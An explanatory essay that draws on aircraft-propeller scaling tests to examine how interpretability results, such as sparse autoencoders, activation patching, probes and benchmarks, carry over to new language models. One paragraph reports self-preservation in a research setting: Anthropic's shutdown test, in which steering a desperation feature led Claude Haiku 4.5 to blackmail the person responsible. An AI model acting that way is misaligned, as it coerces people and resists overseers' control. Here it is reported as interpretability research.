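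Designers usually had to work in the other direction, from an engine and a target speed to a propeller. Durand drew a second set of charts for this on logarithmic scales, where adding lengths multiplies numbers. The designer marked the aircraft's speed and the engine's power, corrected for air density, and drew a line whose length represented the engine's rate of turning. He then drew a second line from the end of the first, at a fixed slope, until it met the curve for the chosen type of propeller. This second line's length gave the diameter. He could then measure off the efficiency with dividers.

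When Lesley retested the models in 1918 with a better correction for friction, some of the peak efficiencies in the charts changed by 1% to 3% (Durand and Lesley, 1919, *Experimental Research on Air Propellers, II*). Even so, the charts were much more accurate than the available theory, which treated a blade as a row of small wings and added up the forces on them. In *Comparison of Model Propeller Tests with Airfoil Theory*, Durand and Lesley tested the simplest version of that theory on 80 of their models. They measured the lift and drag of 48 blade sections in a wind tunnel and used the results to calculate each propeller's performance. Of 300 calculated power coefficients in the normal working range, only 44 came within 2% of the measured value. The average error was 7.6% for power and 3.2 percentage points for efficiency.

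The calculation was too low 153 times and too high 147 times, so no single correction would have fixed it. Better versions of the theory needed corrections for how the blades disturb the air ahead of them and interfere with each other, and engineers had no generally accepted way to calculate these. A designer with the charts could manage without these corrections, as long as his propeller was similar to ones Durand and Lesley had tested.

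The data also helped theorists. *Analysis of W. F. Durand's and E. P. Lesley's propeller tests* plots the speed of the air behind the propeller against the speed of the blade tips, both as multiples of the flight speed. The plot is a straight line within the range of ordinary flight, and its slope depends mainly on the effective width of the blades.

### Why a small model can stand for a large propeller

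All this would have been of little use if the results had applied only to propellers 3 feet across. Durand listed fifteen conditions that might affect a propeller's performance. They included its diameter, the shape and stiffness of its blades, the density and viscosity of the air (viscosity is a fluid's internal friction), and the speeds of flight and rotation. If the model has exactly the same shape as the full-size propeller, a single length describes the size of either one. Dimensional analysis then reduces the list further. A physical law can't depend on whether people measure in feet or metres, so it must be possible to write it in terms of ratios that have no units. In later notation, the result for thrust is

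*T/(ρn²D⁴) = f(J, VD/ν, V/a, …)*

where *ν* is the viscosity of the air divided by its density, *a* is the speed of sound, and the dots stand for the stiffness and density of the blades relative to the air. If every ratio on the right is the same for the model and the full-size propeller, the thrust coefficient will be the same too.

The ratios conflict. A model a third of the size needs a wind three times as fast to match *VD/ν* in ordinary air, but a wind of the same speed to match *V/a*. Durand concluded that a model could meet all the conditions only if it was identical to the original. He therefore neglected viscosity, since he expected the flow around a propeller to be too turbulent for it to matter much. For most purposes he also neglected the compression of the air at high speed and the bending of the blades, which left only *J*. He admitted that abstract reasoning could not justify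 these omissions and that the rule had to rest on experience.

He and Lesley had some evidence from the tunnel. They built propellers of one shape in four sizes, from 30 to 48 inches across, and got nearly the same coefficients from all four. The 36-inch model gave slightly higher values, apparently because its shape was slightly inaccurate.

### The same propellers in flight

To check the rule at full size, Lesley ran flight tests in 1924 at the NACA's Langley Field laboratory in Virginia. The researchers couldn't measure a propeller's thrust directly in flight, as the operators did in the tunnel, so they first had pilots glide with the propeller turning just fast enough to give almost no thrust, and calculated the aircraft's drag from the angle of the glide. The pilots then flew at full throttle. In a steady climb, thrust equals drag plus the part of the weight that acts backwards along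 the flight path, so the researchers could calculate thrust from the drag, weight and angle of climb. They determined the power from the engine's calibration on the ground.

Durand and Lesley (1926), in *Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight*, found that five propellers were nearly as efficient in flight as their models were in tests. Thrust and power were both 6% to 10% higher in flight, and because these errors were about the same size, they nearly cancelled in the efficiency. A designer who used the model charts to match a propeller to an engine would still have underestimated the power the propeller needed.

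Crowley and Mixson, who finished their report in November 1927, flew another five propellers on the same type of aircraft. This time the efficiency was consistently lower than in model tests. It never exceeded 71%, and estimates from models would have been at least 4% or 5% higher. One propeller duplicated a design from the 1924 flights, and a model of that design had been tested in the Stanford tunnel. The full-size propeller gave about the same thrust as the model but took more power.

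Crowley and Mixson attributed the loss mainly to the speed of the blade tips. At a *J* of 0.70, the tips of a 3-foot model in a 40-mile-an-hour wind move at about 180 miles an hour. The tips of the full-size propeller in the worked example move at about 525, more than two thirds of the speed of sound, where the compression of the air starts to matter. They also found that blades twist under load. A propeller with a supposedly better blade section took less power than expected, probably because it had twisted differently from the one they compared it with. Durand had listed both compression and bending among the things he left out, so researchers knew which causes to check when the rule failed. They could also estimate the size of the error, and a designer who took about 5% off a model's efficiency would have been roughly right.

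### Scaling curves for sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers have published many measurements. Some are more useful than others to an engineer who wants to predict how well a method will work on a newly trained language model.

The ones that look most like engineering data are scaling curves for sparse autoencoders. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders of many sizes at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The largest had 16 million features and rewrote activations from GPT-4, then OpenAI's main model. The error in the rewritten activations fell smoothly as the number of features *N* grew, roughly as

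*error ≈ A × N^(−b)*

plus a floor that more features could not remove. With an exponent *b* of 0.1, for example, ten times as many features would cut the removable error by about a fifth. Someone who has trained a few small autoencoders on a model can fit *A* and *b* and forecast the error of a large one, which may save a good deal of money.

She can't look up *A* and *b* for a model that nobody has measured. Gao and colleagues found that larger language models needed more features to reach the same error, and that the error fell more slowly as features were added. This suggests how the curve changes with model size, but it does not give the exponent for her model. The curve also describes only reconstruction, and the connection between reconstruction and concepts is uncertain. *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Scaling in the Presence of Feature Manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025)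 shows in a theoretical model that an autoencoder can keep lowering its error by using more and more features for different parts of one complicated concept. Such an autoencoder would follow a good scaling curve while finding few new concepts.

Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) came closer to a propeller chart. It trained three autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, and checked which concepts had their own feature. The model could name all the boroughs of London, but only about 60% of them had a feature in the largest autoencoder. Common concepts were more likely to have one, and larger autoencoders had features for rarer concepts. The researchers then plotted the chance that a concept had a feature against its frequency in the training data multiplied by the number of live features, meaning those that ever switch on.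 The curves for the three autoencoders nearly coincided, and a concept had about an even chance of having its own feature when this product was a little below 1.

Like *J*, the product has no units and puts devices of different sizes on one curve. The largest autoencoder had only about 12 million live features. For a concept that makes up one in 10 million words of the data, the product is 1.2, so the concept probably has a feature. In an autoencoder with 1 million live features, the product is 0.1, so the concept probably doesn't have one. An engineer could use this to decide how large an autoencoder she needs to find a rare concept, such as a particular nerve agent. However, the curve comes from three autoencoders at one point in one model, so she would be guessing that it holds for hers.

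### Three benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tests on which researchers compare methods. Three large ones for interpretability appeared in 2025.

*SAEBench* is the closest to Durand's grid. For it, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 sparse autoencoders, varying the design, the number of features and how many are active at once. They measured each one in eight ways, including how well it separates concepts and how well it helps to remove unwanted knowledge from a model. Better scores on the usual measures, such as reconstruction error, did not reliably lead to better scores on the practical ones.

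The clearest example was the Matryoshka autoencoder, which has to reconstruct the activations with a small group of features, then with a larger group that contains the first, and so on. In ordinary autoencoders, a specific feature often responds in place of a general one, so that a feature for words beginning with S fails to respond to "short". The nested groups make this less common. Matryoshka autoencoders had slightly worse reconstruction but were much better at separating concepts, and their lead grew with size. The grid covers autoencoder designs much better than language models, since it includes only two small models. An engineer could reasonably use it to choose a design but not to forecast a score on a model fifty times larger.

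*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of detecting and steering 500 concepts in two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion weights. The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a text containing the concept above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. A difference between averages, like the politeness direction described earlier, scored about 0.94, and sparse autoencoders scored about 0.70. For steering, a language model marked each reply from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. A poor mark on any of the three sharply lowered the overall score. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 0.9 on average, and autoencoder features scored less than 0.2.

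Prompting beat autoencoder features on both models, so it is a sensible first choice for an engineer working with a third. The scores themselves are harder to predict. Prompting scored about 0.7 on the smaller model and 1.1 on the larger, while autoencoder features scored below 0.2 on both. Two models from one family are too few to show whether prompting improved because of size, training or something else.

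MIB, short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, covers circuits as well as features. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, used four tasks, such as arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, and five models. To score a circuit, they patch everything outside it and see how much of the model's performance is left:

*faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) ÷ (m(whole model) − m(nothing))*

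Here *m* is performance on the task, and *m(nothing)* is performance when every component has been replaced. If the whole model scores 4, the model with every component replaced scores 0, and the circuit scores 3, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.75. The researchers repeat this for circuits of different sizes, which rewards methods that find small circuits. Methods that estimate each component's effect on the output, or that learn which components to keep, did best. A separate test measured how well methods find where a model stores a particular variable. A method trained on labelled examples did best, and sparse autoencoder features did no better than single neurons.

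Faithfulness is a ratio without units, like the efficiency of a propeller, so researchers can compare it across models of different sizes. Propeller efficiency is useful to a designer because she can calculate the advance ratio *J* before the aircraft exists and then read the efficiency from a chart. MIB has a good measure in faithfulness, but no equivalent of *J* to predict it from. Nobody knows which property of a new model, if any, would predict how faithful its circuits will be.

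### Catalogues of features

Researchers can also look up features that others have found. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, provides sparse autoencoders and related tools for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion weights. Neuronpedia, a public website, hosts features from this and many other collections. Visitors can search for features by concept, see the texts that activate a feature most strongly, read its automatically written label, and try steering the model with it.

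These collections save a lot of work, but they are more like a parts catalogue than a table of performance data. Each entry applies to one autoencoder on one layer of one model. Feature 4,000 in another autoencoder is a different feature, and a developer who retrains the model may have to start again. The labels describe what activates a feature, which is often a poor guide to how the feature affects the model's output.

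Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) addresses this last problem. The researchers asked a Claude model for the colour of grass and found two features that responded to the word "green" and favoured green-related words in the output. Suppressing the first changed the answer to red, but suppressing the second had no effect. The results differed because the two features were connected to different later features. The second fed into features for the numerical codes that programmers use for colours. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing that feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

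They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a particular prompt when they suppressed it. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, ranked the features in each group from their descriptions. In the table, 0 means that the feature that changed the answer always came first, and 1 means that it always came last. Guessing would average 0.5.

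| What Opus 4.7 saw for each feature | Average position of the right feature |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the output words it favours | 0.446 |
| Those texts and the later features it influences most | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of five, 0.355 corresponds to an average rank of about 2.4, compared with 3 for guessing. Both the improvement and the sample are small. If the right feature moved from last place to first in one group out of ten, the average would improve by about as much as it did here. The groups also contain features that the researchers chose because their texts and favoured words looked alike, so those descriptions were bound to do poorly.

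In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) scored autoencoder features by their effect on the model's output and discarded the low scorers, which made steering two to three times as effective. Some of the poor autoencoder results in AxBench may therefore come from choosing the wrong features.

The connections can matter for safety work. Anthropic also compared several desperation-related features in a test where an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and has a chance to blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises the test and refuses to blackmail anyone. Only one of the features had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it, and strengthening that feature alone made the model resort to blackmail.

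In the ten groups, the researchers already knew which feature worked when they asked Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. The request for the colour code came closer to what a practitioner needs, because the researchers used the connections to predict an effect and then tested it. But such a prediction requires features and connections measured on the same model, so an engineer with a new model would have to measure them first. The engineer would then have a shortlist of features to try, but no estimate of how strongly any of them would work.

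### Carrying a result to another model

The most important thing missing is a tested rule for applying results from small models to large ones, or from one family of models to another. Most published measurements come from models far smaller than commercial ones, because researchers can download them and afford to experiment on them. Without such a rule, nobody knows how much of that work applies to a leading model.

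Some researchers have tried to translate between models directly. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, ran the same text through a small model and a large one and fitted a simple conversion between their activations:

*a_large ≈ M × a_small + c*

where *M* is a table of numbers and *c* is a list. They used it to carry a sparse autoencoder from the small model to the large one. As a starting point for further training, the transferred autoencoder cut the computation by up to half. Transferred probes and steering directions also worked well. Oozeer and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, used learned conversions to carry over steering that makes a model refuse harmful requests, in experiments on the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

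These results suggest that different models organise information in similar ways, which any general rule would require. But researchers fit each conversion to one pair of models after running both. It is as if Durand had needed to fly each full-size propeller before he could use the results from its model. The method saves effort, but it does not predict how well a probe will work on a model the engineer has not yet examined.

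A rule would have to relate a method's performance to something the practitioner already knows, such as the model's size. *Scaling Laws for Activation Steering with Llama 2 Models and Refusal Mechanisms* (Ali, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared steering on models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights and found that it became less effective as the models grew. This trend comes from three models in one family, which is hardly enough to establish a law. Larger models may be harder to steer in general, or they may have needed stronger steering than the researchers applied.

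The propeller tests suggest separating these possibilities by expressing the settings as ratios before comparing models. Layer 12 is in the middle of a 24-layer model but near the start of an 80-layer one, so it makes more sense to compare positions as fractions of the total depth. Steering strength could be a multiple of the typical size of the activations, and the size of an autoencoder a multiple of the number of activations it rewrites. If results from several models then fall on one curve, the ratios are probably the right ones. If they don't, something important is missing from the list.

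Language models are harder to match than propellers. Two models of different sizes may also differ in training data, number and width of layers, and training time, and nobody has a complete list of the differences that matter. Researchers may have to settle for a rule that covers part of the problem, as William Froude did when he tested model ships in the 1870s. He found that no single rule would scale up their total resistance, so he divided it into friction and wave resistance, applied his scaling law to the wave resistance, and calculated the friction separately. In interpretability, a simple rule might work for detection even if none works for steering.

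Gemma Scope 2 makes a trial practical because it provides the same kinds of tools for five sizes of Gemma 3 model. Researchers could fit a relation to the four smaller models, publish a prediction for the one with 27 billion weights, and only then measure that model. They would also need to test the relation on another company's models, because success within Gemma 3 might depend on how Google trained that family.

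## Which rules of thumb do practitioners use, and how well have they held?

Engineers who have no chart or tested scaling rule for a problem use rules of thumb, which usually work but have no theoretical guarantee. Billy Koen, an engineer at the University of Texas, thought engineering design consisted entirely of such rules, which he called heuristics. In *How the Academic Community Views Continuing Education* (1994), he described a heuristic as a plausible aid to solving a problem that is nonetheless "unjustified, incapable of justification, and potentially fallible". In one of his examples, engineers at the US Naval Academy learned to estimate the cost of a building by multiplying its weight in concrete by the price of hamburger meat, or of sirloin if the building had a lot of electrical work.

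The hamburger rule works only while the two prices happen to move together, so a cattle shortage would break it. Engineers trust a rule more when they know the range in which it has worked, how it has failed, and why it might not hold outside that range.

### Walls, bridges and wings

Medieval masons made the wall that supports an arch a little more than a fifth as thick as the arch's span. *Reclaiming Engineering in the Minds of the Public* (Hammack, 2021) explains how a mason who could not calculate a ratio did this with a rope. He draped it over a template of the arch, folded it into thirds to mark two points on the curve, and found the thickness from a straight line through one of those points and the foot of the arch. Few cathedrals fell down. The masons did not know it, but the loads on their stone were far below what it could bear. A stone column would have to be about 6,500 feet tall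 to crush the stones at its base, and the tallest medieval spire in Hammack's comparison is 404 feet. The same rule would fail badly for a skyscraper.

The factor of safety is a rule with a better record of its limits:

*factor of safety = load at which the structure fails ÷ greatest load expected in use*

Engineers sometimes call the factor of safety the factor of ignorance, because it allows for things they have not foreseen. Robert Stephenson's bridge over the River Dee, which collapsed in 1847, was designed with a factor of about 1.5, according to Henry Petroski's *Reference Guide on Engineering Practice and Methods* (2000). A royal commission asked other prominent engineers what factors they used, and their answers ranged from 3 to 7. Stephenson had some reason for his lower figure, since dozens of similar bridges had stood for up to a decade or so. But the Dee bridge was the longest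 of its type, and just before the collapse workers had added heavy gravel to protect the wooden deck from hot cinders, which pushed the factor below 1.5. Stephenson was far more cautious with the Britannia Bridge, which had almost no precedent. It turned out so strong that he left off the chains that were supposed to help hold it up.

Aircraft designers use a safety factor of 1.5 today, and US law requires it for airliners. If the greatest load a wing should meet in service is 40,000 pounds, the wing must be able to carry 60,000. Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, trace the number to US Air Corps requirements of 1930 and 1934. The Air Corps wanted one standard for all types, and it took the number from aircraft that were already flying safely with an implied factor of about 1.5 rather than deriving it. A US Air Force review by Schmid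 gives lower factors for crewed spacecraft (1.4) and missiles (1.25).

A safety factor of 1.5 was too low for the Dee bridge but works for aircraft because designers control more of the other uncertainties. They have flight data on loads and test results for their alloys, and mechanics inspect an aircraft after a suspected overload. Zipay and colleagues say the factor covers loads above the expected maximum, bending under those loads, and parts slightly thinner than the calculation assumed. They say it does not cover mistakes in the calculation, poor design, variation in materials or misdrilled holes, though the three engineers have often met colleagues who thought it did.

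The record also includes failures. In 1966 a Boeing 707 broke up over Japan in a gust well beyond its design limit. In 1979 a Boeing 727 fell about 34,000 feet in 63 seconds and landed with all 89 people aboard alive.

### What riveters could write down

Factors of safety are easy to write down because they are numbers, but flush riveting, one of Vincenti's five case studies, began as a manual skill. Ordinary rivet heads stick out from an aircraft's skin and slow the plane down, as American Heritage notes in its account of an early flying boat with flush rivets. The head of a flush rivet sits in a cone-shaped recess, which workers make by cutting into the metal or by pressing a dimple into it, a method that suits thin sheets.

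In the 1930s each aircraft company worked out its own methods for flush riveting. *Invention of Flush Riveting*, an aircraft builder's summary of Vincenti's chapter, reports that the angle of the rivet head ranged from 78 to 130 degrees before 100 became standard. Manufacturers also had to invent tools and test the strength of the joints. By 1939 the tools were a research subject of their own, and Berlin's *Flush Riveting Considerations for Quantity Production* (1939) left aside aerodynamics and strength to concentrate on them. A written standard for the 100-degree rivet followed in 1954, and SAE International's *AS125251B Rivet* (2017) reaffirmed it.

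The standard fixes the shape of the rivet, but driving it still takes skill. *Drilling Rivet Holes*, a US Navy training text, warns that the tool comes so close to the skin that a worker without considerable skill will damage the metal.

### Activation patching step by step

Activation patching is at a similar stage. Software can replace an activation in a few lines of code, but the researcher has to choose what to replace it with and how to measure the effect. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, were the first to test these choices systematically. The basic procedure has four steps:

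1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the saved one.
4. Calculate how much of the clean answer has come back, then repeat for every other component.

The output of a language model is a list of raw scores, called logits, with one for each possible next token. The model converts them into probabilities with

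*P(token) = e^(its logit) ÷ (sum of e^(logit) over all tokens)*

Zhang and Nanda recommend a score based on the logit difference *LD*, the logit of the right answer (Paris) minus the logit of the wrong one (Rome):

*score = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) ÷ (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)*

A score of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean preference for Paris over Rome.

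Suppose, for simplicity, that a model has only three possible next words. All the numbers here are invented.

| Run | Logit of "Paris" | Logit of "Rome" | Logit of "the" | Logit difference | Probability of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 86.7% |
| Corrupted | 1 | 4 | 3 | −3 | 3.5% |
| Component A patched | 1 | −1 | 3 | 2 | 11.7% |
| Component B patched | 4 | 5 | 3 | −1 | 24.5% |

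Component A scores (2 + 3) ÷ 7, or 0.71, by logit difference, and component B scores (−1 + 3) ÷ 7, or 0.29. If the researcher puts probabilities into the same formula, A scores 0.10 and B scores 0.25, so B ranks first.

Component A makes "Rome" much less likely, but "the" remains the most likely word, so the probability of "Paris" hardly rises. Component B makes both cities more likely. A researcher who wants to know why the model outputs one city rather than the other should start with A. The probability of "Paris" would be the better measure if she cared only about how often the model outputs that word.

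Measuring by probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda tested sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, usually completes with "Mary". Earlier researchers had traced the circuit by hand and found two attention heads (components that move information between words) that push the answer away from "Mary". In the corrupted run, the probability of the right name was already down to 3%, so no patch could lower it by more than 3 percentage points, and one of the two heads fell short of the detection threshold. With a stronger corruption that replaced all the names, the probability dropped to 0.05% and this measure missed both heads, though the logit difference still detected them.

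### Choosing the corrupted prompt

Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the model's representation of the key words, so they don't have to find a matching landmark to swap in. The results of a well-known experiment that used this method on GPT-2 XL suggested that the model recalls facts mainly in its early-to-middle layers. When Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment with swapped landmarks instead of noise, the peak near layer 16 largely disappeared. Across their settings, noise gave peaks two to five times as high as swapping did.

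Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into a state that never occurred in training. In the sentences about John and Mary, certain heads copy the right name to the output. These heads gave that name an average of 58% of their attention on clean prompts, but with noise they gave the two names 26% and 21%. Restoring the heads that normally guide them brought back the full logit difference after a swap but only about half after noise. This is good evidence that noise breaks something in this circuit, though Zhang and Nanda call it tentative. They also found that swapping gave sharper peaks in some arithmetic tasks.

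The choice of which word to corrupt matters too. Corrupting the second "John" revealed at most one of the three main copying heads, while corrupting the first "John" and "Mary" revealed all three with almost every technique. Zhang and Nanda advise trying several words. They also advise patching single layers before groups of layers, because patching neighbouring layers together exaggerated the peak by 40% to 75% in their main comparison.

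Swapping activations between two prompts requires them to have the same number of tokens, so that each activation has a counterpart. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) follows this rule on pretrained models. It patches only when words are replaced or misspelled, leaves out pairs of unequal length, and measures the effect in logits. To save compute, it patches only every fifth layer and the second-to-last one, so it could miss an effect confined to a layer it skips.

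Researchers can also patch in the other direction, by putting a corrupted activation into a clean run. *How to Use and Interpret Activation Patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains why the two directions can give different results. If either of two components can produce the answer alone, restoring one brings the answer back, but damaging one has no effect because the other still works. If the model needs both, damaging one breaks the answer, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. A researcher who tries only one direction can therefore miss an important component.

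### Probes, autoencoders and steering

Probe users have a rule not to trust high accuracy on its own. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave every word an arbitrary label, so that "dog" might always be a 7, and trained probes to predict the labels. A probe that does well on this control task is memorising words. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On ELMo, a 2018 language model, a linear probe and a small neural network both identified parts of speech with about 97% accuracy, but the linear probe got about 71% on the control task and the neural network about 93%. Their selectivities were therefore about 26 and 4 points, which makes the linear probe's result much better evidence about ELMo.

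Practitioners commonly start by training sparse autoencoders on a layer near the middle of the model. Anthropic did this for Claude 3 Sonnet because it expected to find abstract concepts there, a reasonable guess but not one based on a systematic comparison. To find rarer concepts, the usual advice is to increase the dictionary size, the number of features in the autoencoder. But larger dictionaries have their own problems. The survey by Barez and colleagues covers features that never switch on, duplicates, single concepts split among several features, and features that change when training restarts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B from different random starting points and found that only about 30% of the features were the same.

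The rule of thumb for steering is to increase the strength until the behaviour changes, and stop before the text gets worse. In *Evaluating Feature Steering*, Durmus, Tamkin and colleagues (2024) tested 29 features related to social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet. At steering strengths between −5 and 5 on their scale, they could change the model's answers without much harm to its general abilities. Some features had side effects even within that range, and one related to gender bias also affected age bias.

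| Rule | Evidence | Known range | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt prompts by swapping similar words | Zhang and Nanda found that noise disrupted a known circuit | Models with up to 6 billion weights; prompts of equal length | Each choice of word can reveal different components |
| Score patches by logit difference | It found harmful heads that probability missed | Tasks with one right and one wrong answer | It ignores all other answers |
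| Try a linear probe first, with a control task | Hewitt and Liang's selectivity scores | Grammar in a 2018 model | The model may not use what the probe finds |
| Start an autoencoder near the middle layer | Mostly custom | Unclear | It may miss features near the input or output |
| Use a larger dictionary for rarer concepts | Anthropic's three autoencoders | One layer of one model | Split, duplicate and unstable features |
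| Keep steering moderate | Durmus and colleagues' 29 features | −5 to 5 in one model | Side effects on related behaviour |

The "known range" column is the weakest. Most entries cover one or two models, often small or old ones, so anyone who applies these rules to a leading model is well outside the tested range, as Stephenson was at the Dee. They can allow for this by asking for more evidence than usual, and might, for example, accept a component as important only if it stands out with several corrupted prompts and in both directions of patching. This is a sort of safety factor, although nobody has worked out how large it should be.

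### How two rules fell

In the mid-2010s, many researchers explained image classifiers with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect the answer. If the map for a photograph of a bird highlighted the bird, people tended to trust it. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depended on what the network had learned. They replaced its weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and redrew the maps. In a second test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise.

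A good map should change completely in both tests. Maps from some methods did change, including those from the basic method, which measures how sensitive the answer is to each pixel. Maps from guided backpropagation, which was popular for its sharp pictures, hardly changed. Some maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects and needs no training. People had trusted the maps because they could see the bird in them, but its outline was already in the photograph.

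In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected that some of these results might come from the choice of images and tasks, so a failed test does not prove that a method is useless everywhere. But the test still shows that a convincing picture is not enough, and researchers now use it on other tools. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with random weights. The features scored about as well on the usual automatic measures of interpretability as those from trained models.

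Sparse autoencoders had become the default tool for many interpretability projects when Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested them on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts (*Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, 2025). The team had some reason to expect autoencoders to do well. If the features match the model's own concepts, a probe that uses only a few of those features should ignore accidental patterns in the training examples and so work better on unfamiliar prompts.

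The researchers trained ordinary linear probes on the activations and compared them with probes restricted to a limited number of autoencoder features. They tested both on prompts like the training examples and on prompts from different sources. The ordinary probes were nearly perfect on both. A probe using a single feature could not fit even the training examples. With about 20 features, the autoencoder probes did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had hoped.

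Further training on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. The team also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstructed activations, and these did worse on unfamiliar prompts than probes trained on the original activations. The autoencoder had therefore lost some of the information the task needed, so picking better features could not have closed the whole gap.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which is stronger evidence for abandoning the default than a single task. They compared probes on 113 datasets, including cases with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. Autoencoder-based probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. The DeepMind team reduced its basic research on autoencoders.

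In reply, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argued for the rule in their title, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. A researcher who has labelled examples of harmful prompts can train a probe to detect them. But if she wants to know what else distinguishes two sets of texts, she has no labels, and a list of features may suggest ideas. The DeepMind team largely agreed, saying that autoencoders were still useful for exploring a model and finding faults in a dataset. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 nine months later.

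These replies make a persuasive case for using autoencoders in exploration, though a researcher who finds an interesting feature with one rarely knows what she would have found without it. For now, the narrower rule is to use a linear probe when there are labels and to consider an autoencoder when there are none.

### What beginners can learn without a mentor

The masons' rules passed from master to apprentice by word of mouth. When builders turned to iron and steel, the rules disappeared, and historians have had to reconstruct them from fifteenth-century pamphlets and measurements of the buildings. Interpretability researchers have put much more in writing. The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), a several-week course in London, publishes its exercises free online. Students build a small language model, patch its activations, reproduce the circuit for sentences about John and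 Mary, and work with sparse autoencoders. Others have already studied these examples closely, so beginners can check their answers.

Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the study of patching methods and was on the DeepMind team, has written many of the field's guides, including a glossary, an annotated reading list and a collection of 200 open problems. He also created TransformerLens, a software library that lets users record and replace activations without writing the code to do so. His *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (2025) advises beginners to spend no more than about a month on the basics before trying small projects.

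Nanda still considers mentors important, especially for teaching research taste, the judgment about which problems are worth pursuing and which results to doubt. A beginner finds out within minutes whether her code runs, but without a mentor she may need months to find out whether she chose a good problem. The written exercises give less practice in this judgment because someone has already chosen the model, the prompts and the question.

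Nobody has a good measure of how much know-how passes this way. Even in aerospace, Zipay and colleagues found that many courses do not teach the origin and use of the factor of safety, so engineers often learn it on the job from colleagues, along with their misconceptions. Because some engineers knew the number but not what it covered, Zipay and colleagues wrote down what it does *not* cover. Interpretability guides could do the same by including failed projects with the prompts, layers and settings that misled the researchers. Beginners could then practice doubting other people's results before they had to doubt their own.

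## Can independent teams check one another's findings?

In 2023 and 2024, three teams studied how the same kind of small neural network solves the same problem, and each came up with a different explanation. The network takes in two permutations, which are ways of rearranging a fixed number of things, and outputs the single permutation that has the same effect as both in turn. Five cards can be rearranged in 120 ways, which gives 14,400 pairs of inputs. Researchers can try every pair, and mathematicians understand permutations thoroughly, so this should be one of the easiest cases in interpretability.

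### Three accounts of one network

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network multiplies matrices, which are square tables of numbers. Mathematicians can assign a matrix *ρ(a)* to each permutation *a* so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation: *ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab)*. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them, and scores every possible answer *c* by

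*score(c) = trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c)⁻¹*

The trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal, and here it is largest when *c* is the right answer. Chughtai and colleagues compared this formula with the output scores of one network. Two families of matrices explained 84.8% of the variation in the scores, and removing the rest did not worsen the network's performance. When they removed the product of the larger family's matrices from the network's neurons, the loss (a measure of error) rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. They found similar patterns in networks trained on six other kinds of operation.

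Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, copied this setup and found almost no sign of matrix multiplication. They concluded that the network sorts permutations into sets called cosets, such as the set of all permutations that move card 1 to position 5. A neuron for this set adds two numbers, one for each input, each of them 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4. Training has tuned the numbers to cancel exactly when the combined permutation belongs to the set, so if they don't cancel, the network can rule out every answer in the set. Five cards and five positions give 25 such sets, which are enough to identify any permutation.

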